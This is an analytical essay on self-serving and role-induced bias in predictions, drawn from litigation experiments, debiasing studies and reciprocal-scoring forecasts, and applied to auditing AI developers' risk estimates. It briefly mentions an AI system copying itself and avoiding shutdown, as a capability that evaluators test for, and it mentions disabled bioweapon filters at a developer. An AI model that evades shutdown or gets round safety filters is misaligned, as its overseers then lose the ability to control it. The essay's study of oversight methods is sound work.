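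The clearest evidence about how people read the file comes from a questionnaire that the players filled in after bargaining. They rated how important a judge would consider each of 16 arguments, eight for each side, on a scale from 0 to 10. Everyone had a role by then, but plaintiffs' and defendants' ratings differed more if the players had known their roles while reading than if they had learned them afterward. Autor says the test rests on the idea that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate once it has been made. He also points out that the timing of the roles no longer seemed to matter for settlement once the analysis accounted for differences in the two sides' perceptions. That is what one would expect if the timing affected settlement by changing perceptions.

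Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, therefore attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. In the 1995 experiment, however, the players who learned their roles late had both read the file without a side and committed to a number in writing. Either could have moderated their later behaviour, and the design can't separate the two effects.

Employees of an AI developer are always in the position of the first group, because they know whose model they are assessing before they read any transcripts. If self-interest affects how they read the transcripts, asking them afterward to predict a neutral judge's ruling can't prevent that bias. At best, it might prompt them to reconsider.

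Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the role-timing experiment in a computer laboratory and obtained results "largely in line" with the original. This independent confirmation is valuable because one small circle of researchers produced the early results, and because related findings have not all held up. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a close variant of a different experiment on self-serving beliefs, with a larger sample, and did not reproduce its main findings. If anything, participants' beliefs were biased in the opposite direction. This result does not bear directly on the accident case, but it is a reason not to assume that people's beliefs are always self-serving.

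### Law students arguing an assigned side

Experiments with law students show that people's predictions can lean towards one side even when they have no personal claim to damages. Many of the people who write a company's risk report are somewhere between a litigant, who stands to win or lose money, and an advocate, who argues for someone else. They work for the company and may own shares in it, but are also expected to give a professional opinion.

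For *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* (2012), Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin surveyed students at four American law schools at the end of moot court competitions, in which students argue an invented appeal. At three of the schools, as far as the researchers knew, the organisers had assigned sides effectively at random. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settlement decisions in civil lawsuits, reports that the students still judged that the evidence and the moral value of the arguments strongly supported the side they had been given. The median student had worked on the case for more than 30 hours over several weeks. Knowing a case well evidently doesn't remove the bias, but the study could not show how soon it begins.

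Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found role-induced bias in law students within 40 minutes. Over six semesters, he collected data from 391 students in his corporate law classes at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, they argued *U.S. v. Newman*, an insider-trading case, as though before the Supreme Court, with one student representing the government, one representing the defendant and one playing a justice. In five of the semesters, students received their roles and about 1,200 words of material in class, read for up to half an hour, and argued for ten minutes. They then predicted in an anonymous survey which side would win at the Supreme Court.

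Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant, a difference of 30 percentage points (95% interval 19 to 41). Among the students who had played justices, 40% predicted a government win. If the justices' predictions are close to what a neutral reader would predict, both sets of advocates leaned towards their own side, though the estimates are too imprecise to show which leaned further.

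In the first semester, Spamann assigned the roles five days in advance and gave students a longer text that included much of the lower court's opinion. The difference between the two sides was 29 points, almost the same as in the other semesters. This is only weak evidence that extra time makes no difference, because he did not randomize the amount of preparation and the estimate for that semester is imprecise. In the last two semesters, he also reminded half of the students that they had been advocates and that he now wanted the opinion of a "neutral, sober observer". The difference among those who saw the reminder was 26 points, which is not detectably smaller than among the others, although the interval is wide enough to include a sizeable effect.

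This exercise differs from the accident case in important ways. The students predicted the outcome after arguing, so arguing may have shifted their views, whereas real lawyers advise their clients before they go to court. The Supreme Court had also declined to hear *Newman*, so there was no ruling to check the predictions against. The comparison with the students playing justices partly makes up for this, but those students were classmates rather than judges.

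It is also hard to tell from an average difference whether any one person is biased. Spamann notes that a 30-point difference could arise even if 70% of the students were unbiased, if the other 30% predicted a win for whichever side they had argued. An auditor could not infer from results like these that a particular employee's estimate is biased.

Spamann calls the effect "role-induced bias" rather than self-serving bias because it can outlast the motive. He credits this point to Engel and Glockner (2014). In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, they had participants sketch the argument for the prosecution or the defence in a criminal case. The bias remained after participants had given up the role and no longer had a reason to favour either side. One explanation is that people make sense of conflicting evidence by building a coherent story, and judge each piece of evidence by how well it fits.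 Someone who built the story while working for one side will still find it convincing afterwards.

Engel and Glockner also describe an experiment by Dan Simon, Douglas Stenstrom and Stephen Read that is closer to the work of a company's safety staff. Participants investigated an alleged case of cheating, some on behalf of the university and some on behalf of the student. The researchers told all of them to be fair and objective, but their judgments still leaned towards the side they were working for.

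### Predicting which offer an arbitrator will choose

In the 1980s, Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman studied a similar problem in labour negotiations by asking negotiators to estimate the chance that an arbitrator would choose their offer over the other side's. In this kind of arbitration, the arbitrator must pick one of the two offers, so the two sides' chances add up to 100%. If a union and an employer each claim a 65% chance of winning, they can't both be right.

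With this design, researchers can detect overconfidence without knowing any of the rulings. Exactly one offer wins in each dispute, so if researchers question both sides of many disputes, their stated chances of winning should average 50%. A higher average means that the negotiators as a group are too optimistic. It does not show which negotiators are overconfident, since one with an excellent offer may be right to claim 65%. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* lists Neale and Bazerman's studies, alongside the accident experiments, among the work that attributes failed bargains to biased judgment.

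The same arithmetic would apply if a company and a critic each estimated the probability that a panel would rule in its favor on a disputed claim about risk. It requires a question with only two answers and predictions from both sides. If a company reports alone to an auditor, there is no opposing estimate to add to its own.

### Small payments and inexperienced subjects

The players in the accident case may have had little reason to think hard, because the bonus was only $1. If careful thought would have raised a player's chance of earning it from 20% to 30%, the effort was worth ten cents. Landeo acknowledges that critics often fault economic experiments for low payments, and describes the evidence on whether larger payments change behaviour as inconclusive, with results that seem to depend on the setting. In *Creating Convergence*, the rewards affected students' grades, which many of them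 presumably valued more than a dollar, and the ordinary pairs still showed a large gap. But these experiments don't show what people would predict with a month's salary at stake.

Larger payments would probably change the answers of people like Ben more than Ana's, because she expects to collect the reward whatever its size. A large enough sum might lead her to reread the evidence against her or ask someone with no stake for an opinion, which could reduce her bias too. It might equally lead her to spend longer on the evidence she already finds persuasive.

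Autor raises a different worry, that participants in the experiments may behave as they think the researchers expect. A student just labeled "plaintiff" might take the label as an instruction to think like one. Paying for accuracy discourages this, though a dollar may not be enough. Spamann explicitly reminded students to set their role aside, but this made no detectable difference.

The other common objection is that the subjects were students and that experienced professionals would do better. Evidence from professionals points the same way as the experiments but is less conclusive. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) found that practising lawyers' predictions in their own cases leaned towards their clients. Eigen and Listokin pointed out that those lawyers had some choice over which side to work for, so they may have taken cases they already thought were strong. In another study,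 Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards were surveyed about which nearby districts were comparable for setting pay. Their answers were self-serving, and this bias was related to failed negotiations. But some respondents may have answered strategically, and they weren't assigned to sides at random. The student experiments avoid these problems, so the case for a causal effect depends mainly on them.

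Babcock and colleagues doubted that experience alone would remove the bias. To learn from experience, a negotiator would have to go to trial repeatedly, receive worse rulings than he expected, and blame his own judgment instead of the judges. Most lawsuits settle, so many negotiators rarely get such feedback. A company that has received only a handful of outside verdicts on its risk reports has had even less chance to learn.

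## Does listing the weaknesses of one's own case remove the bias?

Because experience seemed unlikely to remove the bias, Babcock and colleagues tried a short written exercise in their 1997 experiment with the accident case. Players listed the weaknesses of their own case before making their predictions. The average prediction gap was $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in pairs that did not do the exercise. Later tests on law students and practising lawyers gave weaker results. In the largest of them, a similar exercise made no difference to the average prediction.

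### What the list changed

Before asking players to list the weaknesses of their own case, the researchers told them that people in a dispute don't always think carefully about such weaknesses and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. They added that plaintiffs often receive less than they expected and defendants often have to pay more. Players kept their lists private, so they could admit a weakness without helping their opponent. A developer would lose that protection if an auditor read the list.

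| | Ordinary pairs (26) | Pairs who listed weaknesses (23) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs who settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average rounds of bargaining (no settlement counts as 7) | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average prediction gap | $21,783 | $4,676 |

With so few pairs, the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. The estimate was $4,676 with a standard error of $6,091, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −$7,300 to $16,600. At the low end, the exercise overcorrected, and defendants predicted larger awards than plaintiffs did. At the high end, about three quarters of the ordinary gap remained. Babcock and colleagues wrote that the judgments of players who considered their weaknesses "exhibited no self-serving bias", but the researchers had only failed to detect any. The estimated reduction was $17,107, with an interval of roughly $2,900 to $31,300,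 so the exercise probably reduced the gap, but its effect could have been small or large.

Multiplying each standard error by the square root of the number of pairs gives the standard deviation of the gaps, which is about $20,200 for the ordinary pairs and $29,200 for the pairs who made lists. If the gaps followed a bell curve, two players in an ordinary pair would have been about $25,000 apart on average, ignoring which of them guessed higher, compared with about $24,000 in the pairs who made lists. So the typical pair who made lists may have disagreed almost as much as an ordinary pair, but the plaintiff no longer consistently guessed higher. This matters to an auditor, who receives one estimate from one company, because an exercise that removes the average bias of a group can still leave any single estimate far from what a neutral judge would say.

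A pair can settle easily when the defendant expects a larger award than the plaintiff does. Stopping plaintiffs from consistently predicting higher awards than defendants would therefore help bargaining, even if the two predictions stayed far apart. But the lists may have had another effect too, because a wider gap went with longer bargaining only in the pairs who did not make lists. Perhaps listing weaknesses made players less sure of their predictions, or more willing to compromise whatever they predicted.

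Babcock and colleagues did not report each side's average prediction, so nobody can tell whether the lists brought either side closer to the actual award.

### Looking for contrary evidence

Babcock and colleagues think people neglect or discount the evidence against their own side unless they deliberately focus on it. If someone asks Ana whether her estimate of 1% is sound, she may go back over the transcripts that persuaded her. But if she has to list the weaknesses in her argument, she must look for transcripts she never managed to explain.

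The idea of listing the weaknesses of one's own case came from psychological experiments in which people had to "consider the opposite" of what they believed. In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people became less overconfident when they listed arguments against their own predictions. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff had earlier asked people to explain how things could have turned out differently, which reduced hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were.

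Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, review this work and note that many of the successes came from tasks in which people had no strong motive to believe one answer. One exception is an experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston with people who already had opinions about capital punishment. Instructing them to consider the opposite reduced their bias, but instructing them to weigh the evidence fairly and impartially did not. In another experiment, the technique reduced business students' overconfidence about how many job offers they would receive and when, which they presumably cared about a good deal.

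Warning people about self-serving bias has a poor record of reducing it. In work that Babcock and Loewenstein review, telling players about the bias changed neither its size nor the rate of settlement. Players who were warned expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. In Spamann's classroom experiment, students who saw a reminder to be neutral were more likely than the others to predict a win for the government (42% against 24%), whichever side they had argued. The reminder changed their predictions but did not make them detectably less partisan. Financial incentives have not reliably reduced the bias either. Engel and Glockner offered participants €100 for accurately predicting a court's ruling, but according to Stark and Milyavsky, the offer did not reduce the bias.

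The 1997 instructions combined a list with a warning, so the failed warnings are the best reason to credit the list for the result. But the 1997 warning may have been unusually strong. Stark and Milyavsky quote a longer version of the instructions than the published article does, and in that version players read that plaintiffs' predictions were typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. Without reconsidering any evidence, a plaintiff who believed this could have subtracted $10,000 from his guess, and a defendant could have added $10,000. If everyone had done so, the gap would have fallen by $20,000, close to the $17,107 drop that the researchers observed.

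### Law students as counsel

Stark and Milyavsky repeated the exercise with 468 students from twelve American law schools, who acted as the two sides' lawyers rather than the plaintiff and defendant. The students read the same accident file, with every sum raised by half for inflation, so the judge's award became $45,840. The ten students whose predictions came closest to that award would win gift cards worth $50 or $100. Half of the students read about the bias and listed weaknesses in their client's case before predicting. Stark and Milyavsky had cut one sentence from the older instructions because they feared it was too suggestive.

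Most of the students who received the prompt took it seriously. One student arguing for the defence noted that the driver remembered little, which undermined his claim that drink had not impaired him. Another, arguing for the plaintiff, pointed out that the motorcyclist had waited months to see a doctor.

Without the prompt, the plaintiff's lawyers predicted awards $8,172 higher than the defence lawyers did (p = 0.07). With it, they predicted awards $3,065 lower than the defence lawyers did (standard error $4,244; 95% interval from about $11,400 lower to $5,300 higher). Stark and Milyavsky concluded that the prompt had effectively eliminated the bias in predictions, but they did not report a direct test of the change. Their figures imply a reduction in the gap of $11,237, with a standard error of about $6,200. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of $23,400 to an increase of $900, so the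 evidence suggests an effect but falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

The students also stated what they would consider a fair settlement, regardless of the judge's award. The prompt barely changed the gap on this question, which was $16,351 without it and $15,684 with it. The prompt's effects on the two questions differed statistically significantly (p = 0.021). Someone who has listed the weaknesses of a case may accept that a judge will notice them and still feel that the client deserves to win. Likewise, a developer might expect a panel to reject a grade of "very low" and still consider the risk acceptable.

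Stark and Milyavsky's published averages also give a rough idea of accuracy. Without the prompt, the plaintiff's lawyers predicted about $5,700 more than the award and the defence lawyers about $2,500 less. With the prompt, the plaintiff's lawyers were close to the award, but the defence lawyers were about $4,000 above it. These changes are small enough to be chance, but they illustrate how a gap can close while one side becomes no more accurate, or even moves past the right answer. The award was also only one person's opinion, because the "judge" was an expert with experience of civil litigation who had put a value on the case.

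Before reading the file, the students answered 42 questions measuring their need for cognitive closure, which is a preference for a definite answer over ambiguity. Students with a stronger preference showed more bias, but the prompt was not detectably less effective for them. An auditor could not rely on such a questionnaire to decide which employees need the exercise, because it describes average tendencies and employees could easily guess which answers make them look open-minded.

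The conditions were looser than in 1997. The students did the work online as unsupervised homework, and a few spread it over several days. Stark and Milyavsky excluded seven students who ignored the instruction to list weaknesses. If those seven were especially partisan, excluding them made the prompt look more effective, but only slightly, because they were so few.

### Lawyers with real clients

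Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, tested a similar exercise on 481 practising lawyers from 44 American states. Each lawyer chose a current case likely to go to trial within 6 to 12 months, named the minimum outcome that would count as a win, and estimated the probability of achieving at least that. The researchers interviewed the lawyers again after their cases ended.

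On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64.3% chance of reaching their goal, but only about 57% did. The most confident were the furthest off. Those who put their chances between 86% and 100% succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Lawyers with more than ten years of practice were no better calibrated than the rest.

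The researchers asked 212 of the lawyers first to give reasons why they might fail and then to state a probability. The other 269 gave their reasons afterwards or not at all. Average confidence was 64.3% in both groups. Based on the published spread of the answers, the 95% interval for the difference is about 3.7 percentage points either side of zero. The exercise could therefore have lowered average confidence by at most about four points, roughly half of the lawyers' overconfidence. This is stronger evidence than a small experiment that finds no effect, because the sample was large enough to rule out the possibility that the exercise removed all of the overconfidence.

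But these lawyers were predicting whether they would meet goals they had chosen themselves, not how a neutral judge would rule. They could influence the result by working harder or negotiating well, and they settled 59% of the cases out of court. The researchers also asked the lawyers why they might fail, which isn't quite the same as asking what was wrong with their case. Among those who gave a reason, the largest group (37.5%) began with the facts of the case, but about a quarter began with the judge or jury, for example by calling juries unpredictable. A lawyer can say that about any case without reconsidering the evidence. Eighteen of the 212 declined to give a reason, and Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues kept them in the comparison.

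The exercise appeared to help only one subgroup, lawyers who put their chances below 45%. Among them, those who had first given reasons were well calibrated, while the others were too pessimistic. But average confidence was nearly the same in the two groups, 27.8% and 26.4%. They differed in how often they won, so the exercise can't have worked by making their judgment more realistic. With so many subgroups compared, the difference may be due to chance.

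The follow-up interviews also suggest that experience had not helped because some lawyers remembered their failures as successes, and so had little reason to change how they predicted. When interviewed without an explicit reminder of the minimum goal they had originally named, about 66% of the lawyers said they had reached it, but only 57% had.

### Other ways of making people look

Experiments on related exercises suggest that the choice of task matters. In one, people who had seen only one side's arguments in a legal dispute predicted how many jurors, who had seen both sides, would favour the plaintiff. Their predictions leaned towards the side they had seen, even though they knew their information was incomplete. Requiring them to evaluate the relative strength of the other side's case greatly reduced this bias. But evaluating a case is different from arguing it, because Ana could write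 an eloquent argument that her company's model is dangerous and remain convinced that the argument is wrong.

In a 2023 experiment with 166 participants, people advising claimants predicted awards 69% higher than people advising defendants did. Both groups also found the arguments for their own side about 30% more convincing. The researchers tried warning participants about the bias, asking them to consider the other side's perspective, and using "dialectical bootstrapping", in which a person assumes their first estimate was wrong, makes a second one on that basis and combines the two. These interventions reduced the bias. If the warning contributed to the reduction, the earlier conclusion about warnings was too negative.

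Spamann also cites an experiment in which Mark Schweizer (2018) eliminated the bias by breaking a judgment into parts. Participants separately estimated each probability needed to apply Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, and then saw the answer their estimates implied. Someone who wants a low final number may not notice which of the smaller estimates would produce it, but an experienced risk analyst probably would. Schweizer's participants were not lawyers, and the question was not a legal one.

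### Explaining the mixed results

Chance could explain some of the disagreement between the 1997 experiment and Stark and Milyavsky's. Without the adjustment for inflation, listing weaknesses reduced the gap by about $7,500 in the later experiment, compared with $17,107 in 1997, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. An average that gives more weight to the more precise result is about $9,800, with an interval of roughly $2,800 to $16,900. This average is crude because the two experiments used different roles and instructions, but it suggests that the exercise does reduce the gap in this case, though by less than the 1997 figure.

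Stark and Milyavsky also found less bias to remove. In the original dollars, their ordinary gap was about $5,400, a quarter of the 1997 gap. They suggest that lawyers may be more detached than the people they represent, or that law school teaches students to think like judges. Neither explanation fits all the evidence. The law students in the 1993 experiment were about as biased as the undergraduates, Spamann's student advocates leaned strongly towards their assigned side, and Stark and Milyavsky's own students were clearly biased about what was fair.

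The wording of the instructions is a more worrying explanation. The bias fell most when the instructions stated its direction and perhaps its size. It fell less after Stark and Milyavsky weakened those instructions, and it didn't fall when Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues simply asked for reasons. We would expect this pattern if players were mainly correcting their answers as the researchers had hinted. But the participants, questions and stakes also differed, so three results can't show whether the wording was responsible. A better experiment would give some people only the warning about bias, others only the request for weaknesses, and a third group both.

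Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues think the difference arose because their lawyers had real cases. People who are more invested in the outcome may resist the exercise more. A student who has spent an hour with a file can easily abandon a bad argument, but a lawyer may have spent months building the case and promising the client a good result. Employees of an AI developer resemble the lawyers in this respect. But the lawyers' question was further from the neutral-judge method than the question in the accident case.

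The 1997 experiment is therefore moderately good evidence that a warning and a list together can reduce the average bias in a simulated lawsuit. It is much weaker evidence of how the exercise would affect a developer's risk estimate. The players also had a file with the evidence for both sides, whereas a company's staff can list only the weaknesses they know about. At Anthropic in February 2026, those did not include the disabled bioweapon filters. An auditor could still reasonably ask for a list, since writing one takes little time and may reveal a neglected fact, but should not assume that the resulting estimate is unbiased.

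## Can the method work when nothing will settle the question?

In the accident case, the researchers could check every prediction against the judge's award of $30,560. An auditor who asks an AI developer for the probability of a catastrophe will probably never have a figure like that to check the answer against. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next year at 0.01%, a critic puts it at 2%, and the year passes safely. A safe year was 99.99% likely if the developer was right and 98% likely if the critic was right, so the auditor learns almost nothing about whose estimate was better. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late to be useful.

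A panel of outsiders could still read the evidence and state a probability, and the developer could try to predict it. But the method would then have to treat the panel's figure as the truth. A judge who awards $30,560 decides what the defendant owes, so a defendant who predicts that sum is right about what he will owe. A panel's estimate of 2% doesn't determine the actual risk, so a developer could predict the estimate perfectly and still be wrong about the risk.

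Forecasting researchers have the same problem whenever they ask about the distant future. One response is reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting the judgment of another group of skilled forecasters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended it for forecasting threats to humanity's survival, where feedback on accuracy is slow. They acknowledged that the gains might be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

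### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Forecasting contests normally use a scoring rule, a formula that rewards or penalises forecasters by how close their forecasts came to the outcome. One common rule, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 20% gets a penalty of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. If she believes the chance is 20%, any other answer raises her expected penalty, so she does best by being honest. Nobody can calculate the score without an outcome.

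*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses other people's forecasts in place of the missing outcome. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that don't communicate. Each forecaster submits a number, knowing that the prize depends on its squared distance from the other team's median. Suppose the five members of one team put the chance of some event at 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 20%, so their median is 4%. A member of the other team who said 5% has a squared distance of 1 and earns more than a colleague who said 10%, whose squared distance is 36. If the organisers used the average instead of the median, the single forecast of 20% would pull the target up to 6.6%.

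One worry is that forecasters could earn the prize by agreeing on any number. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people who are asked how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and who win only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer.

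For the careful answer to win out, at least one forecaster must also be certain to do the work in good faith, and the others must know that someone will. The prize must be worth the effort, and everyone must expect careful work to lead to the same number. The other two then have to do the work themselves to match that number. The blogger Scott Alexander states the condition more simply in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*: the forecasters must all expect one another to aim for accuracy.

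A mathematical version shows how much depends on that. Each forecaster gets a private clue about the true value θ, and the clue tends to be closer to θ the more effort she makes. She then chooses a forecast f to make the following penalty as small as possible, where f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth, and π is the size of the reward for matching the others:

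α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)²

Her best choice is a weighted average of what she thinks is true and what she thinks the others will say:

f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of f̄) / (α + π)

If everyone's clues are scattered evenly around the truth, her own clue is her best guide to both quantities, so her two estimates are the same and she reports what she believes.

### Two experiments

Karger and colleagues used questions that could be settled to test whether the method makes forecasts less accurate. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the price of oil, new Covid cases in India and the temperature in New York. The researchers told 423 of them that the five people closest to the actual outcomes would win $100 each. They told another 428 that the prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, people who had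 ranked in the top 2% in earlier forecasting tournaments. The remaining 433 entered a lottery for the same prizes.

The researchers measured each person's squared errors relative to the average in the lottery group, so lower scores are better. The median score was −0.53 among people predicting the outcomes, −0.52 among those predicting the superforecasters, and −0.34 in the lottery group. The difference between the two predicting groups could easily be chance (p = 0.40), and both clearly did better than the lottery group. When the score covered the whole range that people considered plausible instead of only the midpoint, those predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than those predicting the outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03). Predicting a good panel therefore seems to motivate nearly as much careful work as predicting reality.

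This design resembles the neutral-judge method in one respect. The 17 superforecasters on the panel competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, so they had no reason to guess what anyone else would say. A neutral judge of AI risk would likewise give an honest opinion instead of predicting the developer's. The participants, however, had no stake in the price of oil or the weather in New York, so the experiment could show that the method encourages effort, but not that it corrects a bias in someone who wants a particular answer.

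For their other experiment, in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. The forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies, such as a federal mask mandate, and how many would die without any of them. Nobody could check most of these estimates, because the government wasn't going to adopt each policy in turn. The researchers paid forecasters according to how close their estimates were to the other team's median.

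After two weeks, the teams ranked the policies by lives saved in much the same order, although they had not communicated. The correlation between their rankings for 2020 was 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. Later research on real policies supported some of their rankings, such as the low one for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had thought the most effective single policy. That comparison is loose because governments defined their orders in different ways and the forecasters had considered a strict one.

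The forecasts of deaths without a new policy were easier to check, and they were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 deaths by the end of September. The median forecaster had given only a 5% chance to a total above 300,000 for the whole year. The forecasters could still have been right about which policies were best, because underestimating the pandemic need not change how the policies rank. But an auditor who saw two independent teams of excellent forecasters agree so well might have trusted their death tolls too.

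### When everyone shares the error

The mathematical argument for honesty assumes that people's errors scatter evenly around the truth. If everyone's clues are too low by the same amount, and nobody notices, all the forecasts will be too low and nobody will lose any of the prize. A panel of people who all think like the developer could therefore confirm a low risk estimate even if both the panel and the developer were honest.

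A forecaster who does notice the shared error has a reason to hide it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she believes the risk is 10%, expects everyone else to say 2%, and values matching the others four times as much as being right. By the formula above, she reports (1 × 10% + 4 × 2%) / 5 = 3.6%. A larger prize would push her answer closer to 2%. The organisers need a prize to get people to put in effort, but it also rewards people for repeating an error they expect the others to make.

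Karger and colleagues think that choosing forecasters with strong records largely solves this, because nobody then has much reason to expect the others to be biased. However, in an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 forecasters in the Covid experiment said they hadn't always reported their exact beliefs, while the other 12 said they had. The seven put the average difference at only about 15%. Asked why they had departed from their beliefs, four people said they had thought the other group might be biased, and seven said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

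Private information causes a related problem. A forecaster who knows something that the other team doesn't will come closer to its median by ignoring what she knows. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This wouldn't work for a developer's confidential facts, because outsiders can't find them unless the developer reveals them. If a company knew that its bioweapon filters had failed and the panel did not, the company would best predict the panel's ruling by ignoring the failure. The panel therefore has to read the same file as the developer.

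### Four months of argument about catastrophe

The largest attempt to apply these ideas to catastrophes was the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics estimated the probability of various disasters, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. The organisers rewarded good arguments as well as good forecasts, and used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions.

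The two sides remained far apart. The AI specialists' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Opinion within the groups varied even more. A quarter of the AI specialists gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. An earlier paper, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), called this failure to converge the tournament's most puzzling scientific question, since the forecasters had exchanged millions of words and had an incentive to persuade.

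One possible explanation was that participants had to divide their attention among dozens of questions, and many of the superforecasters may have been new to the arguments about AI. In April and May 2023, the institute therefore tried again with a smaller group and a single subject. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe this as an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

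They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried participants were specialists recruited through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years.

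| Median answer | Unworried (9 superforecasters, 2 specialists) | Worried (11 specialists) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI will outperform people at most valuable mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
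| Year by which AI will have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. Their opponents' arguments probably don't explain all of this change. Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the growing attention that politicians and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4, which had made them more hopeful about how society would respond.

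Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other, since both could summarise the opposing arguments well. Different expectations about the near future also explained little of the disagreement. The researchers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

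Much of the disagreement was about timing. The two groups nearly agreed about the chance of severe harm over the next thousand years, but the worried group expected most of the danger before 2100. The groups also started from different assumptions. The unworried participants assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried participants reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and saw humanity as being in the same position as those animals.

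Opponents often fail to convert each other even where evidence is easier to get. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scientists who had run joint projects with their intellectual rivals. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave more complicated answers, often saying that both theories had become more precise.

### Self-interest or different starting points?

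Honest people with no stake in the answer can disagree indefinitely if they start from different beliefs. Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, a worried person gives odds of 1 to 4 that a model is dangerous (20%) and an unworried person gives 1 to 999 (0.1%). They then read the same test transcripts and agree that a dangerous model would be three times as likely as a safe one to produce them. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by three, which takes the worried person to 3 to 4 (43%) and the unworried person to 3 to 999 (0.3%). Although they interpreted the evidence in the same way, the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 43.

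A theorem by Robert Aumann shows that starting beliefs matter. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains it, perfectly rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start from identical beliefs and have common knowledge of one another's current beliefs and rationality. A lasting disagreement therefore means that at least one of these conditions has failed, but the theorem doesn't show which one.

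Self-interest can make people's estimates differ even when they start with the same beliefs. Ana wants her company's model to be safe, so she might decide that the transcripts are no more likely to come from a dangerous model than from a safe one, and leave her odds unchanged. The researchers in the accident case could isolate this effect because they assigned roles at random. But people choose whether to work at AI companies, and those who think AI is very dangerous may be less willing to do so. A developer's estimate could therefore be lower than its critics' even without self-serving bias.

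As far as the published account shows, the participants in the adversarial collaboration were not defending a company's product, yet the two groups' final median estimates differed by a factor of more than 150. An auditor therefore can't infer self-serving bias from a large gap between a developer and its critics. Other kinds of self-interest may still have contributed. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possible influence, and both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. People may follow their peers because they trust their judgment, but also because they want their approval.

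A neutral-judge question is meant to counter bias from self-interest. It might prompt Ana to ask how someone who didn't need the model to be safe would read the transcripts. Its effect on this bias is uncertain, since plaintiffs and defendants gave very different predictions when researchers asked them what a neutral judge would award. The question also gives people no reason to abandon a sincere background belief. An unworried forecaster can predict that a worried panel will say 20%, collect the prize, and still believe that the risk is 0.1%.

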